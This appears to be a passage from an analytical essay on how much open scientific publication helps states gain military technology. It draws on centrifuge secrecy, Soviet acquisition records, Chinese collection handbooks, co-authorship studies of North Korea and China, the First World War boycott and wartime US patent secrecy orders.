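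The American, British, Dutch and West German governments, which had the most at stake, agreed informally in 1960 and 1961 to classify further centrifuge work. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr 2015) shows that the participants had little confidence in the agreement. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, thought that controlling the secret "might be an almost entirely impossible thing", though worth trying. British experts pointed out that enough was already public for somebody to build inefficient centrifuges that could still make bomb material. The talks leaked, first to a trade publication and then more widely, and in October 1960 the subject reached the front page of the *New York Times*.

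Secrecy did slow the flow of information. Four years later, American analysts with access to intelligence reports admitted that they could hardly assess the Dutch programme.

### What the details were worth

*Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964), a secret report by the AEC's contractor Union Carbide, tried to estimate how much sooner different kinds of countries could build a bomb if they knew the details of the best centrifuge the Americans had running. It was in effect an estimate of how much publication would help those countries, made while the details were still secret.

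They sorted countries into three classes by total and per-head consumption of steel and electricity, a crude measure of absorptive capacity. The example countries and the first two columns of estimates below come from the summary the AEC sent to the White House in 1965, as the National Security Archive reports it. The last column comes from the 1964 report itself.

| Class of country | First weapon, with the details | Without them | Extra time without them, 1964 report |
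|---|---|---|---|
| X (Sweden, Japan, West Germany) | 5 years | 8 years | 2–3 years |
| Y (Brazil, India, Israel) | about 7 years | about 9 years | 4–5 years |
| Z (Egypt, Peru, Pakistan) | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment | could not do it alone | probably never |

The two versions give different results for the middle class of countries. On the 1964 figures, a country like India would have gained about twice as much from the details as one like Sweden, which fits Shevlane and Dafoe's prediction that countries in the middle gain most. On the 1965 figures, the stronger country gains slightly more. The poorest countries seem to gain most of all, since they go from never succeeding to succeeding in nine years, but only if someone also sends them advisers and equipment.

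None of this was measured. When Union Carbide (1960) sent the AEC an earlier version of the study, it claimed "no special qualifications" for converting American requirements into those of other nations. Steel consumption is also a poor guide to whether a country has a dozen first-rate engineers. One of the forecasts has nevertheless held up rather well. Pakistan, in the lowest class, enriched uranium with centrifuges, and it had what the analysts said such a country would need: detailed plans, which A. Q. Khan had stolen, Khan's own advice on them, and imported equipment.

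Levin and colleagues also thought the published machine, Zippe's original design, was a bad one, and they included it only for comparison. They estimated that a plant using it to make material for at least one bomb a year would cost a class X country about $107 million and need 867 workers. A plant using the better machine, which was classified, would cost $31 million and need 309 workers. They did not believe anyone would build a plant with Zippe's design. But as the British warning implied, a government that badly wanted a bomb might have paid three and a half times as much anyway.

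Open literature could also lead a government to choose a different route. Levin and colleagues thought that a class Y country that wanted to make a few bombs in secret would choose plutonium from a reactor, partly because the open literature covered reactors but not good centrifuges.

They also believed that the press furore of 1960 had probably led almost every class X country to start some centrifuge work. If so, the news that governments wanted to hide the machine stirred more interest in it than Zippe's reports did. The evidence for this is thin, since the only countries outside the communist bloc that they could name as having a serious programme were Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and West Germany.

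Japan had the published literature and the industry to use it, but still progressed slowly. Its engineers modelled their first machine on those built in Bonn by Groth, whose work was unclassified at the time. Lubricating oil leaked into the rotor and spoiled one of the tests, and the second machine performed much worse than the first. Levin and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of urgency, because Japan expected to buy its reactor fuel abroad.

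### Kemp's twenty countries

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that the basic centrifuge of the 1960s was within reach of nearly all states, without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. He based this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp as saying that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant to enrich uranium for one bomb a year, and that the plant would fit in a school cafeteria and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

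Sources differ on whether they count countries that developed centrifuges independently or those that did so with few resources. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, the interviewer said more than a dozen countries had developed the technology independently. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) counted 14 that had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". A small team can still have a foreign adviser or a stolen drawing, so some of the 14 may have had outside help. Both figures are more than half of the twenty countries.

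That supports Kemp's claim about countries that tried better than his claim about nearly all states, because governments that doubted their engineers may never have started, and a programme that failed after a year leaves few traces. Kemp told MIT News that a state still has to know how to run a research programme. He named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose political and bureaucratic institutions held them back.

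The timing suggests that Zippe's open reports were not enough to produce this success. They had been available since about 1960, yet Kemp dates the disappearance of the technical barrier to the 1970s and 1980s. He attributes it to better engineering and manufacturing around the world, while the centrifuge itself stayed much the same. German and Dutch work had also begun before Zippe reached Virginia.

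But the wartime Americans had good workshops and still did not know which machine to build. With Zippe's design, a Union Carbide team of at most 15 people overcame the technical difficulties and ran a group of linked centrifuges within 15 months. The team also had his two years of results from Virginia and worked for the agency that had employed him, so its speed is better evidence of the design's value than of what a stranger could do with the reports alone.

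Zippe would have spread the centrifuge design even if he had published nothing. He wanted to sell centrifuges and showed people in Europe and America how to make them, while a colleague from the Soviet project rebuilt the same machine for a company in Frankfurt. By 1960 anyone who could visit or hire either man had another way to learn the design.

Zippe's design most plausibly determined which type of centrifuge countries built, however it reached them, while general engineering progress determined how many could build it. The reports probably mattered most to countries that had the engineers but no contact with people who knew the design. The number of successes cannot confirm this, because the reports were open to every country after 1960, leaving none for comparison. Better evidence would come from each programme's early files, and from whether its first working machine had the features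 Zippe published or others its engineers had found themselves.

### A Soviet theory in an American aircraft

American officials worried mainly about what other countries would read in American journals, but the US military also read Soviet research. In one well-known case, a Moscow publisher brought out a short book by the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev in 1962 on how radio waves scatter from the edges of objects. Soviet authorities allowed it because they saw no military use for it. The US Air Force had it translated in 1971.

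Four years later Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at the aircraft company Lockheed, found the translation while his colleagues were trying to design an aircraft that radar would barely detect. Existing methods predicted reflections from flat surfaces well but were inaccurate at the edges, and Ufimtsev's equations corrected this. Overholser's team wrote a program that could estimate the radar reflection of a shape made of flat panels, so Lockheed could compare many designs before building a model. The work led to the F-117, which first flew in 1981. Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed division responsible, wrote in his memoir *Skunk Works* that Ufimtsev's theory made the breakthrough possible.

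The United States was high on the scale, so under the simple version of the Goldilocks idea it should have gained little. Rich's account suggests something closer to the Einstein case, in which even the strongest reader benefits from someone else's insight. His account may overstate the benefit, because the American mathematician Joseph Keller had published a related theory of edge scattering by 1962, and the rival company Northrop was designing stealthy shapes at the same time. American engineers would probably have solved the problem some other way, but the translation may have saved them a year or two while Lockheed was competing for the contract.

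The Soviet Union had the theory thirteen years before Overholser read it but did not build a stealth aircraft. It had capable aircraft designers, but its computers were weaker, and nobody with the authority to order such an aircraft seems to have realized that Ufimtsev's equations could help design one.

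## Publications compared with espionage, purchases and visits

Lockheed found Ufimtsev's theory in a translation. A government that wants foreign technology can also steal it, buy it or send people abroad to learn it. If publications supply only a small share of the technology a government gains, restricting them will achieve little while the other channels stay open. The Soviet Union of the 1970s and early 1980s is the best case for estimating that share, because Western governments obtained some of its records.

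### What the 1982 panel was shown

The National Academies panel, whose report influenced NSDD-189, examined cases in which the United States had lost technology critical to its security. Nobody showed it a documented case in which open scientific communication was the direct cause. The panel was confident that ordinary scientific communication had led to fewer significant losses than legal equipment purchases, espionage, illegal trade and leaks through third countries. It concluded that open communication by researchers posed no material military danger in the near term.

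The panel thought American basic research published in journals had strengthened Soviet science. But published results rarely had a direct military use, and Soviet weapon designers were conservative and slow to adopt new ideas.

The panel worried more about know-how, especially the "recipes" that turn a scientific principle into a manufacturing process, as in microelectronics. It thought that people could rarely convey this know-how well on paper or in a short conversation, and that visitors acquired it by working for a long time alongside a mentor and a research team. Collins had found much the same among the laser builders. The panel also noticed that university laboratories were taking more industrial money and moving closer to product development, so they would have more know-how worth collecting.

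The absence of documented cases is weaker evidence than it may seem. Counterintelligence officers can discover the theft of a blueprint by catching the thief, but an engineer who reads an American journal in a Moscow library breaks no law and leaves no trace in America. Still, American intelligence officials had good reason to look for such cases, and they too ranked publications low as a source. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) attributed the "overwhelming share" of militarily significant acquisitions to clandestine operations and illegal trade. Admiral B.R. Inman, then the CIA's deputy director, told a Senate subcommittee that Soviet and East European intelligence services had made about 70% of the militarily useful acquisitions (*Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*, 1982).

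Inman's 70% includes what those services collected openly, so it is not a figure for theft alone. Most of the rest came through legal purchases, open publications and other Soviet organisations such as the trade ministry, and he gave no separate figures for them. Only a small percentage came from exchanges of scientists and students.

That small percentage does not refute the panel's worry about visitors. The American government already screened exchanges, and according to the CIA, officials had judged more than a third of the 50 proposals in one programme unacceptable in each of the previous two years. A tally of acquisitions also counts mainly documents and equipment, so it probably misses techniques that visitors learned and took home.

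### What the Soviet records counted

The fullest account is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which drew on internal Soviet data. Weapon designers in twelve industries requested Western documents and equipment. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) turned these requests into lists, set a maximum price for each item and assigned it to a collector, such as the KGB, military intelligence (GRU), the trade ministry or one of several scientific bodies. The industries later reported what they had received and how much it had saved them.

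Most of the documents were public. The Soviet Union acquired about 100,000 a year, of which about 90% were unclassified. Some 10 to 20% of the unclassified ones were under other restrictions, for example because a company owned the information or export rules covered it. That gives

100,000 × 0.9 = 90,000 unclassified documents

10% to 20% of 90,000 = 9,000 to 18,000 under other restrictions

90,000 − 18,000 = 72,000, and 90,000 − 9,000 = 81,000.

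So between 72,000 and 81,000 documents a year, roughly three quarters of the total, were freely available.

Soviet military research used only about 20% of all the documents, or 20,000 a year, and the published figures do not show which ones. Classified and restricted documents together numbered between 19,000 and 28,000 a year, so designers could have relied almost entirely on those or entirely on public ones.

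The figures on who collected what are more informative, because they distinguish all the requests that collectors fulfilled from the acquisitions that the Soviets judged most significant:

| Collector | Share of fulfilled requests | Share of the most significant acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| KGB, GRU and East European intelligence services | 60–70% | about 90% |
| Ministry of Foreign Trade | about 15% | about 9% |
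| Academy of Sciences and two state committees, collecting mostly in the open | about 20% | about 5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because several collectors sometimes worked on the same request. Of the roughly 3,500 requests fulfilled between 1976 and 1980, only 5 to 10%, or about 175 to 350, counted as most significant. If the open and academic collectors supplied 5% of these, they contributed about 9 to 18 in five years.

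These shares are divided by who collected the material, not how, so public documents and conference findings gathered by KGB and GRU officers were credited to the intelligence services. The figure of 5% is therefore probably too low for open sources as a whole. The Office of the Secretary of Defense judged that about 76% of the most significant documents and equipment were probably under some form of Western control. The remaining quarter or so is closer to an upper limit for publications, because it also includes uncontrolled equipment. Public material made up about three quarters of the documents, but probably less than a quarter of the acquisitions that Soviet industry valued most.

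### Conferences, NASA reports and machines

The lists named at least 35 conferences in advance as likely sources of particular data. Seven of them, on subjects such as radar, integrated optics and solar energy, together saved Soviet military research about 100 man-years. The most valuable, an international radar conference, yielded better circuit designs for satellite and aircraft radars. Intelligence officers were credited with collecting all this material, and anyone who attended for them could also have asked questions, so the gain may not have come from the published papers alone.

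The seven conferences saved the Soviet Union "millions of rubles", while a single agent, the Hughes Aircraft radar specialist William Bell, saved it several tens of millions. Documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved more than a thousand man-years and about five years of development. Two Soviet industries alone credited acquisitions from the West between 1976 and 1980 with saving more than 100,000 man-years, about a thousand times the figure for the conferences. But conferences were presumably much cheaper to exploit than spies, so they may have been good value.

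From the mid-1970s to the early 1980s, documents from the American space agency NASA and its contractors were the Soviet Union's most important unclassified source on aerospace. They covered the space shuttle's airframe, materials, flight computers and propulsion, and included computer programs for analysing designs. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, they saved Soviet industry years of research and testing on its own very similar shuttle. The Soviet shuttle flew in space only once, without a crew, in 1988, so the documents sped up a project that gave the Soviet Union little military advantage.

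Machines probably mattered more than any of these documents. Through purchases, front companies and smuggling, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western equipment for making microchips. Pentagon officials said this equipment was largely why the Western lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by 1985. Soviet engineers also copied Western chips directly, and one processor's part number imitated that of the Intel original.

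The same officials judged that the Soviet Union was weak at designing, testing and mass-producing advanced equipment, not at basic research or applied science. Such a country can gain more from a working machine than from a paper about the physics behind it, and it can also gain from a long factory visit. Soviet buyers often sent "acceptance engineers" to Western firms for a year or more to check the quality of goods on order, and some of these engineers used the position to steal production data.

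### Why the two reports seem to disagree

The panel found no critical loss caused directly by open communication by the research community. Three years later, the Pentagon described a huge Soviet intake of unclassified documents, but the two findings mostly cover different material. The Pentagon counted documents of every kind, including contractors' studies and test reports on weapons such as the Sidewinder missile and the B-52 bomber, which anyone could get from a Commerce Department service. Much of this was engineering material that a scientist would not have published in a journal. Soviet lists of material to collect from universities also consisted mostly of applied technology and engineering.

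They still disagree to some extent. Soviet evaluators rated some conference data among the most significant contributions to their military projects, so open scientific communication did give weapon designers material they valued highly. But a saving of 100 man-years is hardly the kind of critical loss the panel was looking for.

Officials also disagreed about how particular items had reached Moscow. In February 1982, the CIA believed that Soviet intelligence had acquired plans for the C-5 transport aircraft through industrial espionage. *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1984), which cited CIA analyses, listed the same plans among documents the Soviets had obtained legally. Percentages for each channel are probably rough too, since officials could not settle how the Soviets got the plans for one well-known aircraft.

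### How far to trust the figures

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup*, Pentagon officials refused to explain how they had obtained the Soviet estimates. Many of the records probably came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who passed thousands of documents to French intelligence in 1981 and 1982. Even genuine records could overstate the savings, because the Soviet managers who estimated them had requested the material and had to justify it. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that such managers tended to exaggerate, but considered the totals conservative because they seemed to leave out capital costs.

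The claim that Western material benefited more than 5,000 Soviet military projects a year is less impressive when broken down. The Los Angeles Times reported that about 66% of these projects had their "technical levels" raised, a phrase too vague to show how much they gained, while 27% skipped or shortened a stage of research. The Soviet Union still needed about as long to field an advanced weapon, but the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought the country gained better weapons and spare research capacity.

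The Reagan administration published these figures while pressing for stricter controls on technology, and it had an interest in making the losses look large. Some earlier public claims were wilder. The 1984 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine put Soviet savings in military research and development at far more than $100 billion and called this a conservative estimate. The Soviet records showed savings of 1.4 billion rubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980, or about $2.2 billion at the rate the Pentagon used for research. The two figures cover different periods and acquisitions, but the first is more than forty times the second.

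Exaggeration matters less for comparing channels if managers exaggerated equally about all of them, but they may not have. A manager could probably justify an expensive secret more easily than a report that anyone could have ordered, which would make public sources look less useful than they were. The records also cover only what designers asked collectors to get, so they would omit whatever Soviet scientists learned from reading foreign journals in their own libraries.

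The channels also depend on one another. Inman testified that Soviet collectors combed through everything public to choose targets for espionage. A freely available report may have had little value in itself but shown a spy which company to approach. Science News' *Hearing considers impact of secrecy proposals on science* (1982) also reports his warning that universities could become a bigger target if the government cut off espionage. Open sources made up a small share of what the Soviet Union acquired partly because it could steal and smuggle easily, and a state that found this harder would presumably rely more on publications.

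### A Chinese handbook on open sources

*Sources and Techniques of Obtaining National Defense Science and Technology Intelligence* (1991), by the Chinese collectors Huo and Wang, explains how to gather foreign military research. Both men had worked in the field for about thirty years and taught it at China's defence information centre in Beijing.

Huo and Wang's best-known claim is that 80% or more of intelligence can come from public materials. In the passage, quoted by Gertz (2000) in *Chinese espionage handbook details ease of swiping secrets*, they presented the figure as a belief held "in foreign countries". Elsewhere they wrote that 20% or less of "our intelligence" had to come from satellites, eavesdropping and agents, so they apparently accepted the estimate for China too. Neither quotation includes a count of Chinese acquisitions. Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it might show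 only how much of the information was public, not how valuable it was. Roughly three quarters of the documents the Soviet Union collected were freely available, but its designers valued the restricted material more.

In the chapter *National Defense S&T Intelligence Sources Discussed*, Huo and Wang called documents the most basic source because they are plentiful, cheap and easy to search, but they thought conversation was often more useful. A listener can ask about whatever is unclear, learn details that the written account omits, and sometimes hear of results two or three years before they appear in print. They also considered physical samples easier to learn from than documents, since engineers could measure and test them. They complained that Chinese scientists relied too heavily on documents and underrated conversation. The 1982 American panel had reached a similar conclusion about know-how.

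Much of the work Huo and Wang described resembled a librarian's. *A Summary of Collection Work* mocks people with "romantic notions" of espionage, and *Methods and Techniques of Obtaining Information* describes ordinary economic means, such as buying documents and searching databases, as the most common way to collect. Chinese collectors also kept track of secrecy rules. Huo and Wang reported that the United States had lifted restrictions on more than 56,000 of its defence reports. The reference list of *Sources and Techniques* includes a 1985 report on Soviet collection that the Pentagon wrote and released for unlimited distribution.

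As Gertz reported, Huo and Wang argued that collectors who regularly monitored the same sources would catch accidental disclosures, such as a top-secret American report on weapons development that officials had declassified by mistake. Monitoring was useless, though, if nobody read the material collected. During the Cultural Revolution, they wrote, it sat in warehouses and was "consumed by mice instead of humans".

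According to Gertz, the US National Counterintelligence Center called the Chinese defence industry's use of unclassified information one of the book's "most startling revelations". In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that China also used scientists, students, business people and officials, as well as professional spies, to acquire sensitive technology. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University argued in 2021 that China still turned to open sources first, whereas American agencies mainly used them to support secret reporting.

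The House committee also pointed out that the United States had severely restricted Soviet visitors' entry and travel but did not restrict Chinese visitors in the same way. If long visits pass on know-how, as the 1982 panel believed, the small share attributed to exchanges in the Soviet case is probably a poor guide to what China has gained from them.

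## What citations, co-authorship and secrecy orders can show

Western officials could estimate what the Soviet Union took from foreign research because they had obtained some Soviet records. Researchers who study China or North Korea today seldom have similar records, so they count public information, mainly the references and authors listed in papers and patents. A few economists have instead measured what happened after a war suddenly cut off access to new research.

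### What a citation shows

The simplest method is to count how often papers from one country cite papers from another. A citation is fair evidence that researchers found a publication and thought it relevant, but it doesn't show that they needed it. Researchers cite papers for background or to acknowledge or disagree with a rival, and a physicist may cite a result she had already worked out herself.

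Scientists who cite the best research also tend to produce the best research, but reading it may not be the reason. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger note on the economics website VoxEU that highly productive scientists may mostly cite each other, as the physicists who developed quantum theory did in the 1920s and 1930s.

Patents look more useful, because a patent describes something that somebody might make. A foreign paper cited in a military institute's patent is closer to a weapon than one cited in a university's journal article. But the inventor may not have chosen the reference. According to the economist Daniel Gross's *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), patent examiners apparently supplied most of the references in American patents until 1992, when the patent office made applicants disclose related earlier work. An examiner's reference shows that two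 inventions are similar, though the later inventor may never have seen the earlier one.

Citation counts understate how much secret programmes use open research. People who design missiles rarely publish, so they rarely cite anyone. The Soviet engineers who used NASA reports on the space shuttle would have left hardly any citations for an American analyst to count. A low count can mean either that nobody used the research or that the people who used it did not publish.

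### Watching a programme through its papers

Some analysts study a country's papers to find out what it can do. In 2012 Miray Kas and colleagues assessed countries' nuclear capabilities using scientific networks, which map the links between researchers and their subjects. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, has used a similar technique. According to Tabirian's *IAEA, PNNL Discuss Analytical Models for Nonproliferation* (2015), one of the agency's analysts told a conference that it extracts authors, titles and affiliations and uses software to find clusters of links between them.

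A country whose scientists publish on many connected nuclear subjects probably understands those subjects. Counting publications works well enough for civil research, but it would have badly misled an analyst studying the United States in the early 1940s, when published American work on fission shrank just as the government was starting to build a bomb.

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, investigated whether analysts could predict from scientific papers that an institution would acquire a nuclear technology. In *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications* (2024), they acknowledge that analysts usually detect an acquisition after it has happened. Analysts see only part of what an institution does, and several projects running at once can make the evidence harder to interpret.

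It is also easy to mistake a pattern in a network map for a plan. In *Assessing Intangible Technology Transfer in North Korea’s Nuclear International Collaboration Networks*, Baxter, Hastings and colleagues (2023) examined several thousand articles in nuclear-related fields over fifty years and concluded that North Korea had a strategy for acquiring nuclear knowledge. It changed its foreign partners as politics and sanctions changed, combined nuclear research with engineering, and developed a cluster of institutes with links to each other and abroad. The pattern may well reflect a strategy, but if European universities stopped accepting North Korean visitors and Chinese ones did not, the network would shift towards China without anyone in Pyongyang planning it.

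### North Korea's joint papers

Co-authorship is stronger evidence than citation, because people who write a paper together have usually exchanged knowledge. Pollack and LaFoy's *North Korea's International Scientific Collaborations* (2018), a survey for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, covers papers that North Korean and foreign scientists wrote together between 1958 and April 2018. According to NPR's *Open Scientific Collaboration May Be Helping North Korea Cheat Nuclear Sanctions* (2018), the survey found 1,304 such papers, of which 913 had Chinese co-authors.

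Pollack and LaFoy found at least 100 papers with identifiable significance for weapons or for dual-use technology, which has both civil and military uses. In some of them, North Koreans worked with Romanians on uranium purification in 1991 and 1992, and in more recent ones with Chinese scientists on vibration damping that could apply to missiles. NPR reported that Pollack and LaFoy believed about half of all the papers could have direct or indirect military applications. The share of worrying papers is therefore about 8% or about 50%, depending on how remote a military use one counts.

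In one of the papers, from 2016, a North Korean scientist and Chinese colleagues at Jilin University modelled vehicles with several steerable axles and presented the technology as a way to prevent accidents. Chris Winkler, a specialist in heavy vehicles, told NPR that such axles are heavier and costlier than fixed ones, a serious disadvantage for haulage companies. The 16-wheel trucks that carry North Korea's largest missiles use active steering, and North Korea had illegally imported about six of them before China stopped the shipments. A military motive is therefore plausible, but the paper does not show how much the North Korean author learned from his colleagues or whether anyone used the model to build a truck.

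Counting joint papers also overstates what publication itself contributes. *Intangible Transfer of Technology (ITT)* (2023), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, explains that joint research gives a visitor training, shared data, a mentor and practice with equipment. It gives the example of Rihab Taha, who studied plant diseases for a doctorate in England and later ran Iraq's biological weapons programme. The truck paper mainly records a transfer that took place in person. If a journal had rejected it, its North Korean author would still have known whatever he had learned from his Chinese colleagues, but Pollack and LaFoy would probably not have heard of him.

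Publication can also help the people trying to prevent such transfers. 38 North used articles in a North Korean university journal to map the country's nuclear scientists and distinguish a group working on lithium-6, a material used in hydrogen bombs, from another working on a type of fusion reactor with civil uses. A university could check a prospective visitor against such a map, although 38 North warns that it does not establish how risky any individual is.

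Some of the foreign scientists defended their work. Yongzhou Hu of Zhejiang University, who had worked with a North Korean on drugs distantly related to nerve agents, told NPR that his colleague had not funded the research and had gained no intellectual property from it. A visitor can still acquire skills without funding the research or owning its results. James Hammond, a British geophysicist who studies a volcano on the North Korean border, said it had taken nearly two years to get official approval to bring in his instruments.

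The numbers are much smaller for artificial intelligence. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) counted 161 North Korean papers possibly related to AI between 2017 and 2023, which ranked the country 145th out of 160. About 70 had Chinese co-authors. The search used some 800 terms, including general statistical methods, so it picked up papers that are not really about AI, and it missed North Korea's domestic journals. 38 North cautions that the number of publications is not necessarily proportional to technical capability, and it found no sign that the joint research had direct military applications.

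A publication date can be misleading evidence that a collaboration breached sanctions. In November 2016 the UN Security Council prohibited scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea, and a joint paper on controlling electric motors appeared in 2017. The same four authors had published a paper on the subject in 2016, with funding from the same Chinese grants, so they may have finished the research before the ban.

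### Joint papers with Chinese military institutions

The counts for China are far larger. Many concern the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities with close ties to the armed forces. The Jamestown Foundation describes them as deeply involved in China's military modernisation. Murphy (2024) used a citation database to analyse their scientific publications and their work with American universities. Strider's *From Innovation to Weaponisation* (2025) identified more than 7,500 joint publications from 2020 to 2024 between British researchers and over 50 institutes affiliated with the Chinese military. Strider sells security intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

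In December 2025 the consultancy Strategy Risks and the Human Rights Foundation published a study of two state-backed Chinese AI laboratories. According to Fox News, the laboratories had co-written roughly 3,000 papers with Western researchers since 2020. NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* gave almost the same number but described the partners as "overseas researchers", which could also include people in Singapore or Japan. The universities named in the study, including MIT, Stanford and Oxford, had not answered The Epoch Times's questions when the article appeared.

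A Republican-led committee of the US House of Representatives counted more than 140 papers by Harvard researchers with the Seven Sons, according to Salinas in *Ivy League Elite Quietly Collaborated With China’s Top Defense Universities*. In a separate report, the House Committee on Education and the Workforce, a critic of Harvard, wrote that the university claimed to lack the infrastructure to identify, track and screen such partnerships. If so, Harvard could not have said whether any of the papers were dangerous, and the committees could not have learned this from a count alone.

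A count of co-authored papers depends heavily on which institutions are listed. *Containment Breach*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP on research funded by the US Energy Department, includes the armed forces and the Seven Sons in China's "defense research and industrial base", but also universities that a state defence agency helps to run, state-owned arms companies, and the police and intelligence services. A listed university may have a large medical school, and a paper by one of its cancer specialists could count the same as one on hypersonic flight.

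Who the foreign partner is often matters more than the number of joint papers. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that researchers with Pentagon grants had worked with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. One such project deserves more attention than a hundred papers with a university hospital. Even then, an investigator would need to know what the American partner contributed. The committee also identified three joint degree programmes between American universities and the Seven Sons, which could pass on a good deal of know-how without producing any joint papers.

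These counts do not show which way the knowledge travelled. 38 North estimates that China published about 860,000 of the more than 2.5 million papers potentially involving AI between 2017 and 2023, more than any other country. In some joint projects, then, the Western researchers may have learned more than the Chinese. A better test would compare a Chinese institute's work before and after it gained a Western partner with the work of a similar institute that never had one. Even that would measure the effect of the partnership rather than of open publication, since the institute could read Western journals all along.

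### Scientists cut off by a war

The First World War reduced many scientists' access to foreign research for reasons unrelated to their ability, so it can help show what that access is worth. The war divided much of the scientific world into an Allied camp, which included Britain and France, and a Central camp led by Germany. A boycott of scientists from the Central countries continued after the fighting ended. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Iaria and his colleagues describe severe delays in the delivery of foreign journals. Organisers cancelled international conferences or invited scientists from only one camp. Papers from each camp began to cite less of the other's research, including the best of it.

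Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on it from home. Both groups lived through the First World War, so a general slump in science would not by itself explain a difference between them. Scientists who had relied on foreign research became less productive relative to the others. They produced less Nobel-nominated research and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents.

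According to Schwarz and his co-authors, productivity fell twice as much for scientists who relied on the top 1% of research as for those who relied on the top 3%. If most of the benefit comes from a few papers, the average effect of a publication is a poor guide to the effect of an important one. The most prolific scientists also had the largest absolute declines. That fits Shevlane and Dafoe's "Einstein case", in which even the strongest readers need someone else's discovery, although scientists who publish more also have more output to lose.

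Besides cutting off journals, the boycott kept scientists in opposing camps from meeting at conferences, and they presumably visited and wrote to each other less. The laser builders whom Collins studied learned mostly through such contact. The estimates therefore combine the value of published research with that of personal contact, and probably overstate the effect of publication alone.

### Inventions the government hid

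Gross studied a case in which the American government forced inventors to delay publication. From July 1940 the US patent office could order applicants to keep an invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. It issued about 11,200 orders during the war, on roughly one in 25 applications, covering inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. Between 2005 and 2015 the office issued 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

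Later patents cited the secret patents more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year, because officials had deliberately chosen important inventions to hide. A direct comparison of secret and ordinary patents is therefore misleading, and could make it look as if secrecy makes inventions more influential.

Gross dealt with this problem by using differences in how long inventions could be kept secret. The government could keep an invention filed in 1940 secret for five years, but one filed in the spring of 1945 for only a few months. He compared the gap between secret and ordinary patents filed early in the war with the gap between those filed later. This method works only if officials applied about the same standard throughout, and he found no sign in the records he examined that they had changed it.

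Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after Gross adjusted for field and year. Patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such pattern, so secrecy probably caused the difference. The effect came mostly from patents that other inventors filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions. Long secrecy seems to have delayed later work without permanently suppressing the ideas.

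For firms that did have war contracts, he found no detectable effect. These firms could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, so the people most likely to build on their work may have already known about it. If that is the reason, it supports the premise about counterfactual possession, because delaying publication did little when people could learn of the work another way. Delaying publication may likewise do little to keep research from a state with good spies.

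Besides hiding information, the orders kept firms from getting their patents while the orders lasted, and often from selling the inventions. Gross searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. Terms from secret patents were almost absent from the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. Smaller firms that received many secrecy orders tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some of the missing inventions may therefore be due to lost profits, so 15% is more of an upper estimate for the effect of losing the information.

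Gross checked whether the secrets had stayed secret by tracing new words from the titles of the hidden patents through other patents and a large collection of digitised books. Use of these words jumped only in 1945, as the orders ended. That is good evidence that the public did not have the information, but it cannot show what foreign intelligence services knew, because reports like those Fuchs sent to Moscow would not have changed the wording of American books.

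### From laboratories and firms to weapons

Both studies are good evidence that losing access to research slows capable people down, but neither result applies directly to a weapons programme. The boycott delayed access to the newest research, and the economists measured new ideas, whereas a proliferator usually wants to reproduce something other countries built decades ago. A state trying to copy a 1970s missile has fifty years of literature available and would lose little if next year's papers arrived late.

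These studies also mostly cover established scientists and American firms, which had colleagues, equipment and money. An armed group without a laboratory has no research output that could fall. Gross excluded Manhattan Project patents because officials kept them sealed after 1945. His results hardly changed when he also removed patents on firearms, ammunition and explosives, so they come mainly from ordinary industrial technology.

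For most proliferators these differences probably make the civilian estimates too high. But a single paper can occasionally matter much more than the average, as the withheld American measurement on graphite might have if it had been published. Natural experiments average over thousands of papers or patents, so they measure rare cases poorly. Randomised trials can isolate the effect of one source of help better, but nobody can run one on a state's weapons programme.

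| Method | What it measures | Main bias | Direction of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting citations | Which publications later authors or examiners thought relevant | Counts readers who didn't need the work, and misses secret programmes that cite nobody | Too high for open research, too low for weapons work |
| Counting joint papers | Contact between researchers in different countries | Mixes publication with training in person | Too high for publication, too low for contact that produced no paper |
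| Mapping a country's own papers | What its scientists work on openly, and with whom | Misses secret research | Too low for military capability |
| Comparing scientists cut off by the boycott | Output lost when foreign research and contacts became scarce | Combines journals with conferences and personal exchange | Probably too high for publication alone |
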